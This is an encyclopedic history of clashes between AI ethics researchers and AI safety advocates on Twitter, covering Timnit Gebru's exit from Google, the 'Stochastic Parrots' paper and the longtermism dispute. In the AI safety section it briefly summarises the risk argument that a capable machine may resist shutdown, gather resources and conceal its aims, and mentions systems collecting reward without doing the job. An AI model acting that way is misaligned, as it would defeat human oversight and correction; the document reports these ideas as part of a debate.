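# Clashes between AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates on Twitter, 2020–2024

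## The two communities and how they used Twitter

Between 2020 and 2024, two groups that both regard AI as dangerous argued in public, mostly on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI causes now, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and the concentration of corporate power. People in AI safety mainly want to keep very capable AI under human control and avoid catastrophe. The arguments intensified around a few events: the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

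Outsiders often do not realise that AI ethics and AI safety are separate communities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas in November 2022 that until a few months earlier he had thought the two terms were nearly synonymous. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) repeats the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks it is exaggerated, though less so than he would like.

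### AI ethics

AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, the tendency of programs that score or sort people to make more or worse mistakes about some groups than about others. In 2016, for example, ProPublica journalists reported that software American courts used to rate defendants was biased against Black people. Researchers studying such bias had been meeting at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and in February 2018 they opened a full conference at New York University, now called FAccT. Its launch press release promised more than 450 attendees and listed Google, Facebook Research and the MacArthur Foundation among the funders. One of the two prize-winning papers examined software that helped child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls to a maltreatment hotline. The paper is typical of the field in studying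 a system that a public agency already uses and that affects identifiable families.

Besides faulty code, researchers at ACM FAccT study whether institutions should hand certain decisions to software at all, and who gains money and power when they do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this outlook to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. On this view, a discriminatory hiring tool is the product of a company, a dataset and a history, so correcting the model alone will not fix it.

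Gebru studied algorithmic bias at Microsoft Research and co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers in the field, according to the Social Science Research Council's biography *Timnit Gebru*. She joined Google in 2018, hoping to change the system from inside, according to Communications of the ACM, and led its Ethical AI team with the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington who has held senior posts in computational linguistics. In her lecture slides, Bender (2024) complains that the machine learning field prizes whatever a computer can extract from data and undervalues subject experts. Meredith Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre on AI's social effects, and helped organise staff protests at Google before leaving in 2019. She became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022.

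A year after her exit from Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The announcement, DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), promises research free from Big Tech's influence, with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. In it, Gebru objects that people have raised AI to "a superhuman level", which makes it look inevitable and beyond anyone's control. This objection became much of her later case against AI safety.

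### AI safety

The founders of AI safety began by thinking about machines that nobody had yet built. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a wide public with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, had been working on it since the early 2000s at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and on LessWrong, the web forum he started. Their concern was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that ethics researchers also use "existential" for threats to the survival of a particular person or community.

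The argument for the risk is roughly as follows. Evolution produced human intelligence, so something more capable is physically possible, and engineers may build it soon. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so nothing guarantees that such a machine would value human welfare. Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to resist shutdown, gather resources and conceal its aims while it is still weak. Häggström, who sets out the argument at length and places himself mostly on the safety side, grants that nobody has proved the part about machine goals, but he thinks the case is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

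*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned such worries into tasks that a programmer could start on. Roytburg and Miller list its five problems. Four are how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal, collecting its reward without doing the job, trying dangerous things while it learns, and failing when the world differs from its training data. The other is how to supervise work that is too large or costly for people to check in full. Researchers call the wider effort to make a system pursue what people want "alignment".

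Much of the money for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund what does the most good. The leading grant-maker was Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, says AI safety was a "one-donor field" until government spending overtook philanthropy around 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, funds research and campaigns in public. It wrote the pause letter of March 2023.

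Many effective altruists also hold longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructs the reasoning. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them than there are people alive today. Even a small chance that AI ends or redirects civilisation then outweighs almost any present problem. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias also leads some longtermists to set racial bias aside. But AI safety does not depend on longtermism, since anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it for the sake of people now living.

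The AI safety community grew up largely outside universities. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how it spread its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Critics summarised by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI* are harsher, arguing that close ties to effective altruism and related communities produced a uniform outlook and shut out other voices.

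### What each side wants

Ethics researchers ask companies to be open about how their systems reach decisions, to be legally accountable for the damage those systems cause, and to involve the people affected in the design. They want governments to regulate products already on the market. Safety advocates want companies to solve alignment before they build machines that could overpower people. Häggström reports that by 2024 many of these advocates had come to feel that technical work would not be enough and that somebody had to slow the development of more capable systems.

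The two communities agree on a lot. Bristow and colleagues compare the stereotype of each camp with what its members tend to believe, and find that both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. Both want robust regulation, support many of the same proposals, and fear that design flaws will be much harder to reverse once the technology has spread. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 pause as a sign of this common ground, but that seems a poor example, given how many ethics researchers attacked the letter calling for it.

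The two communities disagree most over whether developers will some day be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People in AI safety generally expect that they will, while people in AI ethics, as Bristow and colleagues describe them, put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. This factual disagreement affects their views on much else, including how to spend money, which laws are proportionate, and whether someone who warns of rogue machines is sincere. The communities also differ in their values. Safety work leans towards the greatest good for the greatest number, including future people, while ethics work leans towards helping those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

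AI companies' conduct gave the ethics side some reason for suspicion. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that the big AI firms were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing products.

### Why the labels are rough

The two communities overlapped at the early conferences. The two main venues for AI ethics, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both held their first meeting in February 2018, but the AIES programme lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among its sponsors (AAAI/ACM, 2018). The public opening panel was about superhuman intelligence. The next morning, the same person chaired a session on value alignment, which included a paper on machines that resist correction, and immediately afterwards a session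 on bias and fairness.

Some individuals and organisations also take up the concerns of both communities. Baum notes that *Concrete Problems* drew praise from both sides, and that Amodei thought its problems applied to present and future systems. AlgorithmWatch, which works on current harms, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) and objects only when human-level or superhuman AI crowds out everything else. Still, Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays inside one field or the other.

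The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are misleading. Longtermism is a position in ethics, and a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face-recognition match is a safety problem for the person arrested. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety and would therefore include nearly all of AI ethics. They argue that this definition fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

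An older pair of terms, "near-term" and "long-term", did worse. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the terms ran together four separate choices:

- whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to look at immediate effects or at distant ones;
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to the extreme.

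Research on how present-day scoring software might entrench inequality for generations fits neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label, because it concerns both current systems and distant effects. Häggström recalls that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, whereas by 2024 many estimates around the leading laboratories had fallen below ten years. He proposed dropping the term "long-term" because it makes little sense for something that many experts think may happen this decade.

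### A split older than the quarrels

The dispute began before 2020 and outside Twitter. In a 2016 *New York Times* article that Baum quotes, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford called warnings of a machine takeover "hand-wringing" and a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared the same worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Baum named the two factions "presentists" and "futurists". His presentists differed from the later ethics camp, because many were engineers who thought talk of superintelligence was unscientific and bad for the field's reputation, and who had no particular interest in social harm.

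For that reason, Baum's 2018 paper proposed an alliance of everyone who cared about AI's effects on society, against those who built it for intellectual interest alone. The allies would make concern for society normal among AI researchers, work on technical problems that arise in any AI system, and build expertise in government that would still be useful when the technology changed. Baum had already argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some measures address both kinds of threat (Baum 2016).

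Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake and argued that each side would benefit from engaging with the other. They argued that people focused on long-term risks should care about the policies and research habits that form around today's problems, because these may shape how the long-term problems turn out. People working on privacy or bias could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy while disagreeing about why it is right.

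These were sensible proposals, but most of them came from the safety side. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Maas worked at the same centre, and Prunkl was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Baum also expected that some researchers drawn in by present-day issues would come to care about the far future, which an ethics researcher could fairly read as recruitment.

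### Twitter's functions

The two communities published in different places. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference and that its newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. People who regularly attended the FAccT conference had little reason to read the LessWrong forum, and few LessWrong writers went to FAccT. Twitter was one place where members of both communities could easily see and answer each other. Machine-learning researchers already used it to announce papers and argue about them within hours. Preprints in particular had no journal to publicise them. Students could address professors on Twitter without an introduction, and journalists and policy staff read the discussions.

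Following on Twitter works in one direction. Anyone can follow a public account without its owner's consent, and the owner need not follow back, so a well-known researcher may reach a hundred thousand people and read posts from a few hundred. A standard post holds 280 characters. For anything longer, users write a thread, a chain of posts in which each one replies to the one before; every link in the chain is also a post in its own right, which others can share without the rest. (From February 2023 paying subscribers could write much longer posts.)

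Twitter users can like a post to show approval, retweet it unchanged to their own followers, reply underneath it, or quote it, which shows the post to their followers with a comment on top. If a researcher announces a paper in a thread of ten posts, a critic who dislikes the fourth can reply under it, where the author and the author's readers can find the criticism, or quote it to the critic's own followers. Those followers see the criticism first, then the fourth post, and see the other nine only if they click through. The author receives a notification in both cases. Since August 2020, authors have been able to limit who may reply to a post, but this does not stop anyone from quoting it.

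Twitter originally showed posts from followed accounts, with the newest first. In 2016 it made a ranked feed the default, though users could still choose chronological order, and in January 2023 it named the ranked version "For You". Software gathers candidate posts, including some from accounts the user does not follow, and estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each one. It then ranks the posts by a score that combines those estimates.

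## Google, Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, 2020–2021

### A biased image tool, June 2020

Six months before Gebru left Google, she argued with Yann LeCun on Twitter about bias. LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Neither of them was an AI safety advocate, but the exchange is a good example of how such arguments unfolded there.

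Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE, a program that takes a blurry picture of a face and generates a sharp one that would match the blurry picture when shrunk. On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user posted a version that anyone could try. The next day another user fed it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back an image of a white man. Andrey Kurenkov, a doctoral student at Stanford, collected the posts that followed in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020) for the online magazine The Gradient.

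On 21 June, during worldwide protests against racism, LeCun wrote, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because it was trained mainly on photographs of white people, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that day, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial she had just helped to teach and asked him to listen for once to people from marginalised communities.

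Other researchers took up the technical question. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with the whole American population as training data, a program that minimised its average error would make almost everyone look white, while one that minimised its median error might not. LeCun then listed several causes of bias, including the model's design, its training goal and how people use it, but said that in modern systems the data mattered most. PULSE's creators also blamed their data. When they retrained the program on a more diverse set of faces, its accuracy on race ranged from 79 to 90 percent, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. LeCun was probably right about PULSE, but his first post read like a general rule, and that rule was wrong.

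By then most people were arguing about manners. LeCun had set out his list in a 17-post thread replying to Gebru. He ended it by calling for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion and asking people not to assume bad intent. Gebru wrote that she had better things to do. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told LeCun that he had lectured a Black woman scholar without asking her any questions, and had then told her to control her emotions. His defenders thought he was debating in good faith and that a mob had singled him out. LeCun protested that the thread was "obviously not just for Timnit" but for onlookers who knew less than she did. A Twitter reply is addressed to one person but written partly for everyone else, so an explanation that helps onlookers can insult the person it is addressed to.

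VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, an opinion column that sides firmly with Gebru, reports that at the end of the week LeCun endorsed an anonymous user's complaint that social justice movements were making real debate impossible. Later the same day he tweeted that he admired Gebru's work and hoped they could fight bias together. It also reports that Facebook's vice-president for AI apologised for how the conversation had escalated. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reported that LeCun then announced he was leaving Twitter. He came back, and in later years he argued with AI safety advocates too.

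### The paper and Gebru's exit from Google

The paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google also began on Twitter. In a private message, Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. In her lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) recalls that four more Google researchers joined them, and that seven authors pooled their knowledge to meet the FAccT conference's deadline of 7 October 2020. She says the paper went through Google's internal approval process before submission, and that the group also sent it to more than 30 people for comments.

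Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* quotes a June 2021 *Wired* investigation, according to which Gebru described the draft to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, in October 2020, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". But in late November, Google asked her either to retract the paper or to remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru asked what the objection was and protested at how the company was treating her and her team.

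On the evening of 2 December, Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. Her post began by mentioning an email from her manager's manager (Fabiani, 2020, *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*). Dean gave the company's version in an email to colleagues that he later put online. He wrote that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it was unwilling to meet. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday, and that Google cut off her work email before she got back.

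Gebru said Google had fired her and Google said she had resigned, but in both accounts she set terms and talked about leaving, and Google refused the terms. The accounts differ over whether she had already resigned. If she had offered to discuss a leaving date and Google chose an immediate one without her, most people would call that a dismissal, even if her offer gave the company's lawyers grounds to argue that she had resigned.

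Google's stated reasons for rejecting the paper were not very convincing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reports Dean's complaint that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", in particular recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. But the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of that work, while arguing that it was not enough. Dean also objected that the authors had allowed only one day for internal review. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, replied on Twitter that Google had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

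The managers' case is stronger than Dean's email made it. *Wired* reported, again according to Google, that managers withheld detailed feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. A commenter on the Language Log post, who admitted having no inside information, argued that engineers with honest technical objections had reason to fear public accusations of racism if they voiced them. The June quarrel shows why someone might think so, but it does not explain why Google removed her so abruptly. *Wired* could not establish who decided to block the paper, or why.

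Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo apologising for the effect of Gebru's departure and promising to look into it. The Next Web's *Pichai's promises do little to quell outrage over Timnit Gebru's Google firing* (2020) reported that the memo only added to the consternation. Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, began to document what had happened to Gebru and called on people inside the company to apologise. On 19 February 2021 Google fired Mitchell as well, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. FAccT's first reviewers had finished before the story broke, and the conference accepted the paper on 22 December. Google still would not let its employees put their names to it, so the published version lists four authors instead of seven, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

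### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues surveyed existing research, without running experiments, and asked whether ever larger language models were necessary, what burdens they imposed, and on whom.

Bender and her co-authors' first concern was energy use. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated in 2019 that one training procedure produced 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That estimate covers an automated search through many possible model designs. For a single training run of BERT, the language model behind Google's search engine, the same researchers estimated about 650 kilograms, close to the emissions from a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Bender and her co-authors cared as much about who suffers the environmental harm. Rising seas threaten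 the Maldives and floods had just hit Sudan, but hardly anyone was building language models for speakers of Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

They also thought companies were training models on text that nobody had examined. A huge dataset can still leave most people out. Two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men, and surveys found that women and girls made up 15 percent or less of Wikipedia's contributors. Developers who filtered out pages with sexual words probably removed many places where gay and transgender people talk to each other. Because old text stays in the data, a model can preserve attitudes that a society has moved away from. They recommended collecting only as much text as a team has the budget to document.

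"Stochastic Parrots" argued that the resulting bias is also hard to test for, because a tester has to know in advance which groups a model might treat badly, and these differ from country to country. Automatic tests can be unreliable too. The paper therefore called for local people to be involved before anyone put a model to use.

The title comes from their argument about meaning. People who talk to each other build up a shared picture of the world and guess at each other's intentions. The authors argued that a language model has no picture of the world and no intentions. It strings together word forms from its training text according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning", and is therefore a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). Readers supply the meaning, because they cannot help treating fluent text as if someone meant it. The authors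 gave the example of a Palestinian man whom police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They also worried that nobody is accountable for what such a program writes, and complained that research money was going to models that were good at manipulating language instead of to work that might lead to actual understanding.

Little of this was radical. An academic who saw the submitted draft described it to *Wired* as "middle of the road", and the Language Log post described the finished paper as so bland that Google's reaction looked self-defeating.

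### How the arguments stand in 2026

The claim about meaning has held up worst. By 2026 language models were proving conjectures that had been open for years. The models cannot have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them before. And symbols strung together without regard to their meaning would almost never form a valid proof.

More direct evidence comes from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), in which Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues gave several models written descriptions of invented languages whose rules go against the common patterns in ordinary text. A program that relied on surface patterns would tend to give wrong answers. Across three kinds of task, the models' answers shifted in the direction predicted by the meaning of the rules. Some models got complex translations exactly right, though weaker models did less well. The researchers conclude that this refutes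 the strong version of the parrot claim, that a model can never do more than reuse patterns.

Someone defending the 2021 paper could argue that it described a different kind of program. Bender defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, and companies now train their models much further than that, which affects what the models can do. Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites work showing that models with only the first, predictive stage of training seem unable to say outright whether a sentence is grammatical. But this defence treats the paper as accurate only about the models of 2020 and concedes that current models are not parrots. It also doesn't support the paper's complaint about misdirected research, since the approach its authors suspected of leading nowhere has led to new mathematics.

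The arguments in "Stochastic Parrots" about energy, undocumented data, bias and accountability are unaffected by models producing correct proofs, because a proof can be correct regardless of how much electricity the model used or whose writing it was trained on. The mathematician Najib Idrissi likes the tools and still shares some of these concerns. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to prove things as a normal part of his research, and says that he is extremely concerned about their environmental, economic and political consequences. He also supports part of the paper's warning about fluent text. When a model gives him a promising argument, he has two or three other models look for mistakes, then reads it critically himself, even if the models agree.

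Two of the paper's authors returned to the metaphor in 2026, when Salvaggio (2026) called it "increasingly contested". Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, writes that the phrase was meant to name a logical error, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent machine must be intelligent. People still make this error, but the case for the intelligence of the 2026 models no longer rests on their fluency, because a mathematician can check a model's proof regardless of how well it reads.

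Bender's views have changed less. In a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she wrote that the models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent", a view Lupyan calls an insult to people's intelligence. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing label since researchers coined it in the 1950s. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*, a September 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she and Hanna dismissed essays about "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. One can agree with her about the marketing and still think that anyone who says the models handle only form needs to explain how they find valid new proofs.

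The metaphor may also do harm that its authors did not intend. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that people who think of a model as a parrot will underestimate what it can do, and so be more exposed to its risks and less inclined to demand the regulation that ethics researchers want.

### What people argued about on Twitter

Shaping AI, a research project at the University of Warwick, studied the Twitter debate about the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. In autumn 2021 the team asked British experts which AI controversies of the past decade mattered most. Gebru was the only person the experts named as the subject of a controversy. The team picked five disputes that drew heavily on research. They concerned "Stochastic Parrots", the ProPublica investigation of court software, a data-sharing deal between Britain's health service and the AI company DeepMind, a study that claimed to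 predict sexual orientation from photographs, and the long-running question of whether machine learning can lead to human-level AI.

For *Twitter analysis of selected AI controversies* (2023), Shaping AI researchers searched Twitter's full archive for tweets from 1 October 2020 to 18 January 2022 containing phrases such as "stochastic parrots". They downloaded every matching tweet and the whole conversation around it, then decided which conversations were about the dispute and sorted those by topic. They also had one of OpenAI's language models classify a random sample of 1,000 users by their profile descriptions to see who was taking part.

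Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) reports that the main topics in the debate about "Stochastic Parrots" in the paper's first year were corporate research culture, women in the technology industry, and environmental impact, which the paper itself had raised. Extinction risk was not among them, though human-level AI was a main topic in a separate dispute about machine learning. This is good evidence about conversations that mentioned the paper, but searches of this kind would miss people, including any safety advocates, who discussed Gebru's exit without mentioning it.

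Shaping AI ranked the parrots debate "deepest" of the five. University of Warwick's *Forms of Engagement* defines width as the number of direct replies to a tweet and depth as sustained exchange, which the team measured by the length of reply chains. The court software dispute was the broadest, with many people reacting to the same posts. In the parrots debate, people kept answering each other. The likeliest reason is that most of the prominent participants came from the technology industry and from research, and many would have had jobs or colleagues affected by what Google did. A long chain is not necessarily thoughtful, since two people trading insults can also produce one.

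In March 2023 the team had about 35 British experts assess the five disputes at a workshop in London. The group that looked at the parrots debate judged that it raised major issues but involved only experts, with little visible involvement from regulators. They thought the economics of big technology companies made the debate hard to resolve, and that it might have left those companies less willing to pay for ethics research.

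### How AI safety people reacted

Yudkowsky posted about AI ethics on 28 December 2020, less than four weeks after Gebru's announcement. The post begins, "Is somebody in 'AI ethics' Terribly Concerned about". The quotation marks and capitals are plainly mocking, and Häggström calls the post a "snide remark". The opening does not mention Google or Gebru, and the date alone is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was reacting to her case. Häggström cites the post as one of the few examples he could find of a safety advocate belittling AI ethics. He found that most of the calls for the other side to step back came from the ethics camp.

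Yudkowsky was impatient with discussions of AI ethics before the Google affair. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a post from before 2020, quotes his prediction that "ethical" discussion would be an "attention-grabbing distraction from technical issues". He wrote that the ethics of building a bridge is that it should not fall down and kill people, and that the hard part is knowing how to build one that stays up. This reverses the distraction argument by treating ethics as the distraction. One commenter pointed out that he was talking about the ethics of future human-level machines, not biased software, but an ethics researcher could still easily read the line as a judgment on her own field.

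Gebru's opponents in 2020 were LeCun and Google's managers, not AI safety advocates, and the argument was about racism, corporate power and academic freedom. Bristow and colleagues find that the tension between ethics and safety became prominent only from about 2023. "Stochastic Parrots" did contain grounds for a dispute with AI safety advocates, because anyone who believes that language models merely string words together will regard warnings about their future power as hype. Few people drew that conclusion in public until March 2023, when the pause letter cited the paper in support of its warning and the paper's listed authors objected.

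## The dispute over effective altruism and longtermism, 2021 to early 2023

Gebru and her colleagues had criticised a company's conduct. From 2021, critics also targeted the moral philosophy behind much of AI safety and the rich people who funded the work. Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian and former longtermist, did the most to start this criticism. Torres had published a book defending longtermism in 2017 and had spent several months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

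### Torres's case against longtermism

The first of Torres's two essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), begins with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to research on existential risk, that climate change would not be an existential risk unless warming ran out of control. Torres asked why anyone facing decades of famine and mass migration would not call them an existential risk, and traced the answer to an argument from philosophers at Oxford.

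The argument starts from the premise that people matter equally whenever they live, which Torres accepts. Bostrom calculated that 10²³ people (a one followed by 23 zeros) could exist if humans settled the galaxies nearest to ours, and vastly more if they lived as computer simulations. Suppose someone could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty today or benefit one in every ten trillion of those 10²³ people. The second option would help ten billion people, so anyone who simply wants to help as many people as possible should choose it.

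Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, argued in an academic paper that when judging an action, we can often "simply ignore" its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties. They also estimated that if 10²⁴ people are still to come, spending $100 on making superintelligent AI safe does as much good as saving a trillion lives. This requires the $100 to lower the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of future people.

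Torres's main objection is that this arithmetic makes present suffering look negligible. Bostrom had called the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He had also called a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", and had written that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four". Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw grants to Bostrom's institute, argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries produce more innovation. Torres feared that a government that took such reasoning literally could use it to excuse atrocities. Torres notes that Häggström, who is sympathetic to AI safety, had expressed the same fear.

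Torres also disliked the future that longtermists wanted to protect, in which posthumans colonise space and simulated people live in bliss. Torres thought very rich people liked longtermism because it let them stop worrying about poverty and global warming and feel morally better for doing so. The investor Peter Thiel, who gave the keynote at an effective altruism summit in 2013, complained a year later that people spent "way too much time thinking about climate change" and "way too little thinking about AI".

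In October 2021 the online magazine Aeon published Torres's longer version of the case, *Against longtermism*, which calls the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". The essay found readers well outside the AI field. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism*, for example, endorses the argument and objects that people who do not take climate breakdown seriously have captured the word "long-termist".

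The quarrel was already personal. Torres wrote in Current Affairs that three colleagues had dropped out of joint projects because longtermists pressured them after an earlier critique. Torres also retold the story of an early effective altruist who criticised one of the movement's ideas in a Facebook group. He said that the post disappeared within an hour and that an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, rang to tell him not to question the movement.

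### How longtermists replied

Longtermists first complained that the quotations left out context. Bostrom's sentence about priorities one to four begins "For standard utilitarians", and he was working out the implications of a theory he does not hold. Straight after the line about a small misstep, he added that perhaps we should regard both the collapse of civilisation and human extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Beckstead's claim applied only "other things being equal", and in practice they are not, because a donation goes much further in a poor country. While writing the thesis, he gave thousands of dollars to anti-poverty charities out of a student income of about $20,000.

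These corrections are fair to Bostrom and Beckstead, and Torres should have included the missing words. But the corrections do not change the arithmetic. Greaves said in a 2020 interview that there was a clear place for transferring money to the world's poor, but that longtermist thinking "suggests that something else may be better still". Torres was therefore right about how the strong version of longtermism ranks present and future people. There was much less evidence that longtermists would hurt anyone because of this ranking. Some had proposed limits on what people may do for the sake of the far future, and 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, told readers not to take harmful jobs.

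A deeper disagreement concerns people who might never exist. Longtermists often introduce their view by saying that future people have moral worth, which few would dispute. *A Harmful Idea*, a critical essay, objects that this understates the view, because in its stronger versions failing to bring a happy person into existence is as bad as losing a living one. Longtermists answer with a thought experiment that compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Survivors of the first war might rebuild, and the world could be full of people again in a few thousand years, but after the second nobody would ever enjoy anything again. Most people feel that the second war is worse by far more than the extra one percent of deaths. This is good evidence that we care about humanity continuing, but it does not show that 10²³ possible people outweigh a billion poor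 ones, since someone can want humanity to have a future without wanting as many people as possible in it.

The best reply for AI safety in particular is that it doesn't need longtermism. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes the "orthodox" believers in AI risk as people who think a few elite engineers will determine whether humanity survives the next decade or two. If there is a one percent chance that AI kills all eight billion of us in that time, the expected loss is 80 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres quotes, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten.

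Torres's objection works against people who multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical population, but not against someone who thinks the probability is large. To answer that person, a critic has to argue about what AI will be able to do and whether anyone can control it, and Torres spends little time on either in the essays. Longtermism still affects how much a donor gives to AI safety rather than to malaria nets, so it helps explain where the field's funding came from.

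### August 2022

Torres had written in Aeon that it was difficult to overstate longtermism's influence. An employee of Bostrom's institute replied in *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's “Against Longtermism”* that overstating it was easy, since most people had never changed their lives because of it. That was true, but longtermism became much better known in the summer of 2022. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out that August, Time magazine put effective altruism on its cover, and Musk recommended the book on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy".

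The New Statesman suggests that Musk, who runs a rocket company, liked it because it gives a moral reason to settle space. MacAskill argued that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. He also said the world does too little about climate change, though he thought an engineered disease or a tyranny kept in power by AI could be worse. A year later, in *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*, Torres (2023) remembered the movement as "flying high" at this point.

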